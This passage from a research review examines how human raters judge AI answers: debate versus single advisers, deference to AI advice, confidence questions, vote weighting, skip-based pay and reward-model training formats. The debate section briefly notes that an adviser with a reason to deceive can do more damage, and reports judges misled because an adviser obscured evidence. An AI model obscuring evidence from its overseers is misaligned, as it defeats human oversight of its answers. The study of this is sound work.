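| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Combining the rows, judges finished with the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the adviser is wrong on a share e of the claims, the expected accuracy is therefore

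accuracy with one adviser = (1 − e) × 84% + e × 37%

This comes to about 61% if the adviser is wrong half the time, 72% if it is wrong a quarter of the time, and 79% if it is wrong a tenth of the time. Debate scored 70.1%, so it would have beaten the single adviser only if the adviser was wrong more than about 30% of the time.

This estimate assumes that judges would treat a more reliable adviser the same way, though they would probably trust it more if they knew its record. It also treats an assigned falsehood as equivalent to an honest mistake. An AI told to defend a claim that its training contradicts might argue badly, whereas a mistaken AI may present its error as fluently as its correct answers. But an adviser with a reason to deceive could do more damage than a mistaken one. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the human judges' errors in Michael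 and colleagues' experiment arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

The adviser's error rate also helps reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Debate improved Brier scores in the COVID-19 trial from 0.335 with one adviser to 0.231, while reading both arguments worsened them in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. Caution helps when an adviser is wrong half the time but hurts when it is wrong a quarter of the time.

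*Open consultancy*, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would give anyway, is a harder test for debate and closer to what most raters of AI answers face. When Recchia and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no published human experiment in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a modern frontier model, and their own two attempts failed. With AI models as judges, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no consistent overall advantage for debate over open consultancy. Debate did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right, which is the trade-off the break-even condition describes.

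*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses AI judges and a single adviser that doesn't have to defend an assigned falsehood. According to Carro and colleagues, it found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise, the extra argument gives the judge no new information.

### Committing to an answer first

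A designer can delay the AI's answer instead of adding a rival one. Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice is a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature that makes them think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported that such features can reduce overreliance on AI. Shi and colleagues recommend testing a design in which raters answer first, because the raters in their study gave up so many useful corrections.

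A feature that makes people suspicious of everything will reduce overreliance but may still lower accuracy. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, measured both overreliance and *underreliance*, which is doubting or correcting output that contains no errors. These measures correspond to the two sides of the break-even condition.

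Committing to an answer first doesn't prevent deference. Everyone in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies gave a probability before receiving any help, yet in the first study the probability participants put on the AI's answer still rose from an estimated 53% to 81%. In the COVID-19 trial, judges who started with the right answer and then heard an adviser argue against it kept their answer only about half the time. Judges did show some discernment, as those who started with the wrong answer switched about three-quarters of the time when the adviser was right. None of these experiments included people who saw the advice before answering, so they can't show whether committing first reduces deference.

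The system can also store a rater's early answer as an independent label, even if the rater later abandons it. In Shi and colleagues' study, the majority answer of raters working without AI help was right and Sonnet's was wrong on 12.7% of all items. A developer who kept only the final, assisted answers would lose many of those corrections. *PrivacyAlign* already collects labels before raters see an AI comparison, so storing both versions would be a small change. Deciding which version to believe when they differ is harder. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between human and AI answers, and on average these did no better than relying on whichever source was more accurate overall.

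### Whose second opinion

How much a second opinion can add depends on its source. If one AI model makes a mistake, another may well make it too, and a rater who sees them agree will have even less reason to doubt the answer. Shi and colleagues measured how closely the errors of different sources coincide, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail on the same items. The score was 0.60 for Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and 0.41 for human raters and a model. Someone who could always tell which source was right would reach 74.9% accuracy with the two models, and at least 78.1% with people and either model.

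Other people can therefore be a better source of second opinions, but they seem to help more by voting than by talking. When Carro and colleagues combined judges into small groups, majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. When groups of people discussed the debate they had just read, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another condition, each participant discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose by about three points, which was not statistically significant.

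An interface could also offer evidence without a second opinion. In the fact-checking study that Shi and colleagues build on, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that raters relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. Without a verdict to defer to, raters have to reach their own conclusion, although the AI still selects what they read. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers could also consult evidence, but they began looking for it after they had seen the AI's answer.

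## What asking raters for their confidence adds

Many raters in these experiments became more confident in an AI's answer even when it was wrong. If developers knew which labels a rater doubted, they could give those labels less weight or send the items to someone else. A confidence probe collects this information, but it can ask three different things:

| Question | Possible response | What it measures |
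|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that your choice is right? | "70%" | Probability of being right |
| How much better is the answer you chose? | "Much better" | Strength of the preference |
| Do you want to judge this item? | "I'm not sure" | Whether confidence reaches a minimum |

A rater may be certain that one answer is slightly better because it has one fewer typo. Another rater may suspect that an answer gives a dangerous dose of a drug but be unable to check. This rater would strongly prefer the other answer if the suspicion is right, but may be only 60% sure that it is. Nvidia's scale from −3 to +3 and Whitfill and Slocum's dollar amounts both measure strength of preference, so they don't record this doubt directly.

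Developers can use raters' stated confidence as data, for instance by giving confident labels more weight. They can also ask about confidence in the hope that having to state it will make raters think harder. A question may work well for one purpose and badly for the other.

### Reasons for and against an answer

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual success. When well-calibrated people say they are 70% sure, they are right about 70% of the time. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) cites earlier research in which people who said they were 90% sure were right only about 75% of the time. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people think of evidence for their chosen answer and neglect evidence against it.

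In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. They chose an answer and stated the probability that it was right, from 50% to 100%. For a second set of questions, they first had to list every reason they could find for and against each option and rate the strength of each reason. The researchers analyzed the results of 68 participants.

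| | No reasons | Reasons for and against |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| **Average stated confidence** | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| **Calibration score (lower is better)** | 0.022 | 0.005 |

The calibration score is the average squared gap between confidence and success, so a score of 0.022 corresponds to a typical gap of about 15 percentage points, and 0.005 to about 7. The improvement in calibration was significant, but the four-point rise in accuracy was not.

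The second experiment tested which reasons mattered. Its 200 volunteers answered 30 scored questions without giving reasons. They then answered 30 more and, after choosing each answer, wrote one reason supporting it, one contradicting it, or one of each.

| Reasons requested | Correct, before and after | Calibration score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| **Supporting** | 62.4%, 62.2% | 0.020, 0.018 |
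| **Contradicting** | 63.8%, 65.3% | 0.015, 0.009 |
| **One of each** | 64.5%, 64.6% | 0.012, 0.006 |

Only the contradicting reason significantly improved calibration, and accuracy hardly changed in any group. Calibration improved by the same amount, though not significantly, among people who wrote one reason of each kind, so the table alone doesn't show that writing only a contradicting reason works better. But calibration didn't improve when 44 more people wrote one reason for each option before choosing. Koriat and colleagues noticed that people who wrote both kinds often used the contradicting reason only to qualify the supporting one.

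People found it hard to argue against their own answers. The table leaves out 11 participants who wrote mostly supporting reasons when asked for contradicting ones, but the improvement was still significant when they were included. If a rating form asks for "one reason your choice could be wrong", someone would therefore need to check what raters write. The usual request to justify a choice asks for a supporting reason, and giving one neither helped nor hurt here.

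Confidence is useful for weighting labels only if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A rater can be perfectly calibrated without meeting this condition, for example by being right 65% of the time and always reporting 65% confidence. *Resolution*, a measure of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, rose from 0.009 to 0.018 in the first experiment, but the change wasn't significant. Even after writing reasons on both sides, people were more confident when they had strong reasons for their chosen option, but the strength of their reasons for the other option made no difference.

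Training improved calibration roughly as much as listing reasons did. Koriat and colleagues describe a course in which 12 people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and received feedback on their calibration. Their score improved from 0.015 to 0.005, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement didn't carry over to questions with different content. Listing reasons needed no feedback, but it took about three minutes per question. A developer with thousands of similar items might therefore do better with one round of feedback than with a long form on every item.

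Both methods may work partly because people learn from them which way to move their confidence ratings. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein raise this concern in *Categorical Confidence* about the few remedies for overconfidence that have worked. In the group that wrote contradicting reasons, average confidence fell by only about one point, so people didn't sharply lower their confidence in every answer. But a rater who has learned that high ratings look bad might report less confidence without getting any better at recognizing wrong answers.

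### When the question changes the judgment

*Reactivity* is a change in people's performance caused by measuring it. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reviews studies in which people rated their confidence while working on a task. Some performed better than people who gave no ratings, some worse, and some no differently.

The effect of asking people for their confidence may depend partly on how confident they already are in their reasoning. In one experiment, older adults solved visual puzzles with or without rating their confidence. Giving ratings helped people who were confident in their reasoning and hurt those who weren't, even after the researchers accounted for ability. Average performance hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed both effects.

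The wording of a confidence question can also affect how people perform. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, asked some people to rate something irrelevant to the task, such as whether two squares were the same color. Giving these ratings affected their performance only if the question contained the word "confident". Rephrasing ordinary confidence questions to avoid the word largely removed the effect. It is therefore safer to ask raters "How likely is it that your choice is right?" than "How confident are you?"

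Two sets of experiments reached opposite conclusions about how rating confidence affects decisions in simple visual tasks. *Confidence ratings increase response thresholds in decision making* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) had students judge which of two colors filled more of a rectangle, or which of two circles held more dots. After each choice, the students either rated their confidence or pressed a number picked by the computer. *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024) also used dots, but in some rounds students gave their choice and confidence in a single click, from "definitely left" to "definitely right".

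| Experiment | When students gave their confidence | Accuracy without rating | Accuracy with rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Li and colleagues, colors** | After the choice | 79% | 82% |
| **Li and colleagues, dots** | After the choice | 85% | 87% |
| **Double and Birney, first experiment** | In the same click | 78% | 75% |
| **Double and Birney, second experiment** | In the same click | 79.2% | 71.3% |
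| **Double and Birney, second experiment** | After the choice | 79.2% | 79.8% |

Li and colleagues found that students who rated their confidence took longer and seemed to want more evidence before choosing. The pictures stayed on the screen until the student chose, so a cautious student could keep looking. Double and Birney showed the dots for only 0.16 seconds, so cautious participants couldn't gather more evidence by waiting. Raters can reread an AI answer, so their task is more like the experiments in which confidence ratings helped.

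But many preference scales, including Nvidia's, combine the choice and its strength in one click. This format lowered accuracy in the dot experiments, except when students waited 4.5 seconds before seeing the buttons, presumably because they had already decided. Raters who have spent several minutes on two answers may also have decided before they reach the scale, so they may lose little accuracy. Asking which answer is better and then how much better would avoid the risk but require one more click.

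More recent evidence is also mixed. *Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 94 patients with depression and 97 healthy people. Rating their confidence slowed both groups but improved accuracy only in the healthy group. *Reporting Confidence Reduces the Benefits of Response Revisions* (Siedlecka, Litwin and Paulewicz, 2025) found no evidence that confidence ratings improved performance on simple visual and memory tasks, and people who rated their confidence gained less from revising their answers. A developer who lets raters revise their labels should test whether a confidence question makes them less willing or able to correct a mistake.

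### Weighting votes by confidence

Suppose one rater prefers answer A and two prefer answer B. A majority vote picks B. If the developer knows how often each rater is right, and they make their mistakes independently, a better method is to give each vote a weight equal to its log-odds:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the rater is right. A rater who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of zero, and the weight rises steeply as p approaches 100%.

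| | Weight for A | Total weight for B |
|---|---|---|
| **A's rater is right 90% of the time, each of B's 55%** | 2.20 | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 |
| **A's rater is right 60% of the time, each of B's 55%** | 0.41 | 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40 |

If the first rater reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, A has about an 86% chance of being the better answer. If the rater reports 90% but is right only 60% of the time, the evidence for A and B is almost exactly balanced. The developer's formula still uses a weight of 2.20 and gives A about an 86% chance.

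Such errors can make a whole dataset worse. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time. Two report 70% confidence, and the third always reports 95%. The third rater's weight is 2.94, while the other two have a combined weight of 1.69, so the weighted vote always follows the overconfident rater and is right 70% of the time. A simple majority vote would be right 78% of the time.

In *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation*, weighting people's rankings by confidence didn't improve the combined result, apparently because confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Developers can reduce this problem by testing raters on items with known answers and replacing their stated confidence with their actual success rate. For a rater who says 90% but is right 75% of the time, this cuts the log-odds weight from 2.20 to 1.10.

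Another approach estimates raters' reliability without asking how confident they are. The method in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) starts with a guess at the true preference for each pair, estimates how often each rater matches it, and uses those estimates to improve the guess. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. This avoids relying on raters' opinions of themselves, but if most raters make the same mistake, any method based on their labels alone may treat the few who are right as unreliable.

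### Paying raters to admit doubt

Raters who earn a fixed amount for each label have no reason to skip an item they don't understand. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that gives them one. The developer hides a few questions with known answers in the task and bases a bonus on those. Their example uses three such questions and a bonus that starts at 10 cents. The bonus doubles with each correct answer, stays the same if the worker skips, and drops to zero if any answer is wrong.

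A worker who has built up 20 cents and is 70% sure of the next answer can expect 0.7 × 40 = 28 cents by answering, which is more than the 20 cents they would keep by skipping. If the worker is only 40% sure, the expected amount is 16 cents, so skipping is better. More generally, if the developer wants answers only from workers whose confidence exceeds a threshold T, a correct answer should multiply the bonus by 1/T. Answering then multiplies the expected bonus by p/T, where p is the worker's confidence, so it is a gain only if p is greater than T.

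A choice between two answers needs a threshold above 50%, because a rater who guesses has a 50% chance of being right. With a threshold of 75%, each correct answer raises the bonus by a third. To keep the maximum at 80 cents with three hidden questions, the bonus would start at about 34 cents.

Shah and Zhou prove that theirs is the only rule that both rewards honest skipping and pays the minimum to workers whose attempted answers are all wrong. Guessing on three questions with two options each earns an average of 10 cents out of a possible 80 under this rule, compared with 40 cents if the developer pays separately for each correct answer. However, someone who skips every question keeps the starting bonus, and Shah and Zhou show that, in practice, no rule can take that money away without giving honest workers a reason to guess.

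They tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, such as labeling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers had to answer every question and earned a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 could skip questions and were paid under the new rule, and 35 could also report how sure they were and were paid under an extended version of the rule. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered. Majority votes usually improved too, often with half as many errors or fewer, and the total cost was similar or lower.

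The experiment changed the screen and the payment together. No group had a skip button with ordinary pay, so the button alone may account for some of the benefit. Shah and Zhou also doubted that workers would fully understand the payment rule during a short task. A developer could first test the simpler change of adding a skip button while keeping ordinary pay.

The payment rule is harder to use for AI feedback, because it requires questions that have correct answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference labels usually have no "true label", since people can legitimately prefer different answers. Developers could hide factual items among matters of taste, but a rater who could tell them apart would be careful only with the factual ones.

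Skipping also removes mostly difficult items from the dataset, and these may be the ones on which the model most needs correction. Sending skipped items to experts would keep them in the data.

A skip button should be separate from the tie button. A tie means the rater judged the two answers equally good, while a skip means the rater can't judge. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters comparing AI answers could choose "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". The second option combines raters who are sure both answers are wrong with raters who can't judge them.

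Ties can still carry information about difficulty. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the median tie rate for pairs of models on Arena was 11.4%, and 21.1% for models that were nearly equal. Raters also differ in how readily they declare ties. Among the experts judging aesthetics pairwise in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Before treating a rater's ties as evidence that the answers are equal, a developer should check whether that rater calls nearly everything a tie.

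### Predicting what others will say

Weighting answers by confidence won't make a correct minority's answer win if the mistaken majority is just as confident. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, give the example of the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people wrongly say yes, because they know it is a large, historic city. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they report about as much confidence as the others.

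People who answer yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while people who answer no expect to be outvoted. Prelec and colleagues therefore ask people to predict how others will vote, and select the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than predicted.

An invented example shows how this could work for AI feedback. Of 100 raters, 65 prefer a polished summary of a court ruling, and 35 prefer a plainer one because they notice that the polished version leaves out the dissent. The 65 predict that 90% of raters will choose the polished summary. The 35 predict only 70%, because they know that the omission is easy to miss. The average prediction is 83%, but the polished summary gets only 65% of the votes. The plainer one gets 35% instead of the predicted 17%, so it wins.

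Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions for which they also collected confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence weighting. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, but that difference wasn't significant. Errors fell more for state capitals (48%) than for general knowledge (14%).

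Later tests on forecasts found smaller gains. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, had people predict football games, US elections and basketball games. The table shows how often each way of combining their predictions was correct.

| Forecasters | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
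| **Football, everyone** | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| **Football, high scorers on a knowledge test** | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| **Elections, everyone** | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| **Elections, high scorers on a knowledge test** | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| **Basketball, mostly enthusiasts** | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The surprisingly popular method did best among knowledgeable people, but it beat majority voting by only two or three football games and three or four elections. It can't uncover knowledge that nobody in the group has, and asking people whether they are experts is a poor way to find those who have the knowledge. The 32 election forecasters who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable" did worse than the full group under all three methods. Using their answers, the surprisingly popular method got only 71.8% of the races right.

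Most AI feedback projects also collect too few labels per item for this method. With three raters, one person's vote changes the result by 33 percentage points, so a difference between votes and predictions may mean little. A developer could use the method only for a few important, disputed items and recruit more raters for those. The method suits questions with a correct answer better than questions of taste. If most people like detailed answers and a minority prefers short ones, the minority may know that its taste is unusual without knowing anything the majority has missed.

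Predictions could also help set raters' pay when nobody knows the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues describe the Bayesian truth serum, a scheme that rewards raters for accurate predictions and for choosing answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. In theory, honest responses earn the most, but raters would have to trust a rule that is harder to explain than doubling a bonus.

### Confidence in recent AI feedback

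Few studies from 2025 and 2026 ask people who judge AI answers how likely they are to be right. Recchia and colleagues collected probabilities to calculate Brier scores, and the DxHF experiment recorded participants' certainty. Both teams used these responses to analyze their results. Most preference datasets record only how strongly raters prefer one answer over another. MultiPref, for example, has 10,461 comparisons on a five-point preference scale.

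*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) had people and an AI judge decide which of two stories was more similar to a third and rate their confidence. The AI judge gave its highest confidence rating to 69 sets of stories and agreed with the human raters on 92.8% of those. Agreement reached 97.0% when the human raters were also most confident and was much lower when they were unsure. But when the AI judge was slightly less confident, it agreed with confident people no more often than chance and agreed more often with unsure ones. There was no correct answer to settle these disagreements. The scale also mixed two of the three questions, since the lowest rating meant both stories were equally similar to the third.

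To use confidence as data, developers need to know who gave each label so that they can check each rater's record. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that datasets with several raters per item rarely keep the individual labels. MultiPref does, with two crowd workers and two screened experts for each comparison, but Nvidia's original HelpSteer2 scores are already combined and don't identify the raters. Nobody outside the company can use those scores to check whether its most decisive raters were also its most accurate.

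## Whether better-structured labels train better models

Developers collect labels mainly to train models, so the most useful experiments change how raters respond and then measure the resulting models. These experiments are rare because they require two sets of labels for the same answers and at least two trained models. The main ones compare scores with choices, and their results conflict on which trains a better reward model.

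### The same answers, scored and compared

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected human labels for 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. Thirteen crowd workers scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three workers' labels for each item, then checked whether the scores favored the same answer as the choices.

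| | Choices: tie | Choices: first answer | Choices: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores: tie** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Scores: first answer** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Scores: second answer** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The scores and choices disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. (The article's text gives 58% for people, but in its tables that figure is for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that did the same tasks.) In most of these disagreements, covering 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats favored opposite answers in only 14.2% of all pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same answer about two-thirds of the time.

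Even those reversals may have little to do with the format, because different people gave the scores and made the choices. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often a fourth worker's choice matched the majority choice of the other three, counting a half match when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same method, the scores and choices in the table agree 63.1% of the time. Two groups of three should agree more often than one person agrees with a group, so the format may still have had some effect. But much of the disagreement between scores and choices could be ordinary disagreement between raters.

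The workers' explanations suggest that the format can change what raters look for. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, and neither answer followed the rules. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the longer one, and one of those two found it more interesting. Those who scored the answers separately gave the longer one a 2 for breaking nearly every rule and the shorter one a 4. However, the article's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which scorers reward dense answers and choosers reward accurate ones. A handful of examples can't show which pattern is more common.

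A follow-up changed only the display. Raters saw both answers and scored each from 1 to 7, and these side-by-side scores disagreed with the original separate scores on 58% of the pairs, almost the same rate as for choices. This suggests that seeing a second answer matters more than whether raters score or choose, as it did for the professional translators who marked errors in one text or two. But the follow-up had no group that scored the answers separately again. If such a group would also have disagreed with the original scores on nearly 60% of pairs, the display had no effect.

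### Tests that favor their own format

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on scores and another on choices. They used labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few from people. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Human judges compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, either by choosing between them or by scoring each separately. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

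| | Judges chose | Judges scored |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model trained on choices** | +11.2 | +4.3 |
| **Reward model trained on scores** | +5.3 | +5.0 |

Training on choices looks twice as good as training on scores when judges choose between answers, and slightly worse when they score them. The 0.7-point gap in the second column could easily be chance. The pattern was clearer in both directions when GPT-3.5 did the judging with a different type of reward model. The model trained on scores led by 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 scored answers, and the model trained on choices led by 47.3% to 43.9% when it chose between them. But GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels, so the reward models may have learned its habits in each format.

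The two reward models also used different losses, which could have caused the pattern. To check, the researchers converted the scores into choices and trained both models with the same loss. Each model still did better when GPT-3.5 judged in the format of that model's training labels, so the labels seem to have caused the pattern.

A developer who trains on side-by-side choices and tests the result with a side-by-side vote may therefore overestimate the improvement for users, most of whom see only one answer. Also testing with answers shown one at a time would reveal any overestimate.

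The experiment can't show which format is better for training, because the amounts of data were unequal. Five answers to a prompt produce five scores but ten pairs, so there were 46,500 choices and 24,600 scores. The choices also cost $600 to collect, compared with $150 for the scores.

### What to do with the strength of a preference

In Nvidia's 2024 dataset, the same raters scored both answers and then stated a preference, which allowed a fairer comparison of two ways to train a reward model. One is regression, in which the model learns to predict the scores, and the other is Bradley-Terry training on the preferences. Wang and colleagues used the dataset for what they describe as the first comparison of the two methods on matched data.

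They tried the plain Bradley-Terry loss and two versions that use the strength of the preference, with m standing for that strength (1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better") and "gap" for the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's:

plain loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−gap)))

margin loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(m − gap)))

scaled loss = m × plain loss

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one:

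| | Rater said "slightly better" | Rater said "much better" |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain loss** | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| **Margin loss** | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| **Scaled loss** | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The margin loss subtracts the strength from the gap, so a 2-point gap is too small when the rater said "much better". This assumes that each step on the rater's scale equals one point on the reward model's scale, and there is no particular reason it should. The scaled loss only gives strong preferences more weight.

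The team tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets an item right if it gives the better answer a higher score. The second column shows the results for a model that the team trained first on helpfulness scores and then on choices.

| Training method | Choices or scores alone | Scores first, then choices |
|---|---|---|
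| **Regression on all five qualities** | 92.4 | |
| **Regression on helpfulness only** | 93.0 | |
| **Plain Bradley-Terry** | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| **Bradley-Terry with margin** | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| **Scaled Bradley-Terry** | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model differ by 0.3 points, or about nine items if every item counted equally. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Recording preference strength helped only with a suitable loss, and the margin version did no better than the plain one.

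The plain Bradley-Terry model was better than the helpfulness model at telling right from wrong answers in math and programming (97.9 compared with 95.8), but worse on safety and on difficult comparisons between chat answers.

Combining the two kinds of label gave the best result, a score of 93.7. The widely reported score of 94.1 includes one more step, in which the team extended the change in the model's parameters between the two stages of training by about half.

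Choices could plausibly add something to scores, because when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. But the combined model also learned from more labels than either of the others, and the team didn't test whether a second batch of scores would have helped as much. Collecting both kinds still seems worthwhile, because raters who have read two answers closely enough to score them need little extra time to say which is better, and in early experiments, preferences calculated from the scores were a poor substitute for asking raters directly.

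The experiment tests how best to use two labels from one side-by-side task, so it provides no evidence about showing the answers separately. Both answers were on the screen when the raters scored them, so the scores may already have had whatever benefit comes from seeing a rival answer. The raters also chose between the answers after scoring them, and their choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in their scores.

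### Reasons as training data

The raters also explained their preferences, and Wang and colleagues tested whether a reward model could learn more from the explanations and choices together than from the choices alone. They trained a model to read both answers, write a justification like a rater's and then name the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0.

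The written reasons made the model slightly worse. The team cautions that the dataset was small and the raters wrote freely, so a more structured form might produce more useful reasons. Writing a reason might also improve the raters' choices by making them more careful. The experiment couldn't detect this effect because every rater had to write a reason.

### Smaller models and a wider gap

The near-tie between scores and choices did not hold for smaller models. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) used the same Nvidia data to train reward models from 40 chat models, all much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama in the earlier study. Regression did better than Bradley-Terry for 37 of the 40. Across all of them, it averaged about 76 on RewardBench, compared with about 63 for Bradley-Terry.

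| Starting model | Regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| **Falcon3-10B** | 85.9 | 57.7 |
| **Phi-3-small** | 72.4 | 74.1 |

Guessing would score about 50, so Bradley-Terry training largely failed for some of these models. Ahrabian and colleagues found it less stable and more prone to *overfitting*, in which a model memorizes its training examples and learns little that applies to new ones. They suggest that the gap narrows as the starting model gets stronger, which would explain the near-tie at 70 billion parameters. Their results offer little support for this, since Gemma-2-9B had the best regression score but a wider gap than average, at nearly 16 points.

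Regression could learn from all the original items, but the preference dataset used for Bradley-Terry training left out about 30% of them. It excluded the pairs on which raters disagreed most and those with no clear winner, because plain Bradley-Terry training can't use ties. Each remaining pair also gave the regression model ten numbers, five for each answer, but gave the Bradley-Terry model a single choice. A small model trained on a few thousand examples may need that extra detail.

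Other differences also favored regression. The regression models went through their data twice and the Bradley-Terry models only once. RewardBench needs one score per answer, so the researchers combined the predicted scores for five qualities into a single number, using the weights that best matched a separate set of the raters' preferences. The regression models therefore got some help from preference data too. The Bradley-Terry models learned only which answer raters preferred, so the experiment did not test the scaled loss, which had done best in the earlier study.

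This is still a good reason for a developer with a small model and budget to collect scores. But it isn't evidence that people score answers more accurately than they choose between them, since the same people gave both labels in the same sitting.

### Adding a level to a comparison

When a reward model is trained on choices between answers, its scores have no fixed meaning. The best model from Wang and colleagues scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to about 2.7. Their regression models, trained on ratings from 0 to 4, mostly gave scores in that range, so a developer could discard every answer that scored below 3.

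*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to get a meaningful scale from comparisons by adding one rough label to each answer: good, normal or bad. Its reward model predicts a probability for each possible rating instead of a single score. Suppose it gives the chosen answer a 70% chance of deserving an 8 and a 30% chance of deserving a 5, and gives the rejected answer an even chance of a 5 or a 2. The chosen answer has the higher rating with probability

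0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

Training raises this probability. The quality labels also push each answer's ratings into the right part of the scale, so two bad answers both end up near the bottom even though one won the comparison.

The added labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1.0 points across four model sizes. On RewardBench, accuracy fell for all four sizes, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. A developer who needs to know whether an answer is acceptable might still want the labels, because these benchmarks only test whether a model ranks two answers correctly.

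The averages leave out RewardBench because some of its items have leaked into training data, which is also a reason for caution about the two Nvidia-based comparisons. Wang and colleagues noticed that in some of RewardBench's hardest chat items, the "better" answer is the one GPT-4 preferred. Their best model came within about 2 points of a leading competitor on the items that people had judged, but trailed by 11 to 19 points on those that GPT-4 had judged. Small differences on this benchmark may therefore partly reflect GPT-4's preferences.

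The choice of training algorithm also matters. Wang and colleagues used the same labels and their best reward model to train a chat model with two different algorithms. The chat model scored 58.6 on Arena Hard, the benchmark of difficult user prompts, when trained with PPO and 85.0 when trained with REINFORCE. They also trained chat models directly on the raters' choices, without a reward model, and the models scored about 53 whether they used the plain, margin or scaled loss. Changing the algorithm could therefore improve a chat model more than months of work on a feedback interface.

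### Scoring first, then comparing

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* describes a commercial system that uses both kinds of label to train the model behind AI search on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. Raters first give yes-or-no labels for the firm requirements, then compare the answers on matters of degree such as richness and ease of use.

The training reward keeps the two kinds of criteria apart as well. It multiplies a score for the firm requirements by a score for usefulness:

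reward = requirements score × usefulness score

The requirements score is a geometric mean, which drops sharply if any one requirement fails. An answer with a usefulness of 0.9 that meets all three of its requirements gets a reward of 0.9. If it fails one by inventing a fact, the reward falls to about 0.19. A simple average of the same four numbers would fall only from 0.98 to 0.73, and the model might learn that a lively invention is worth the penalty.

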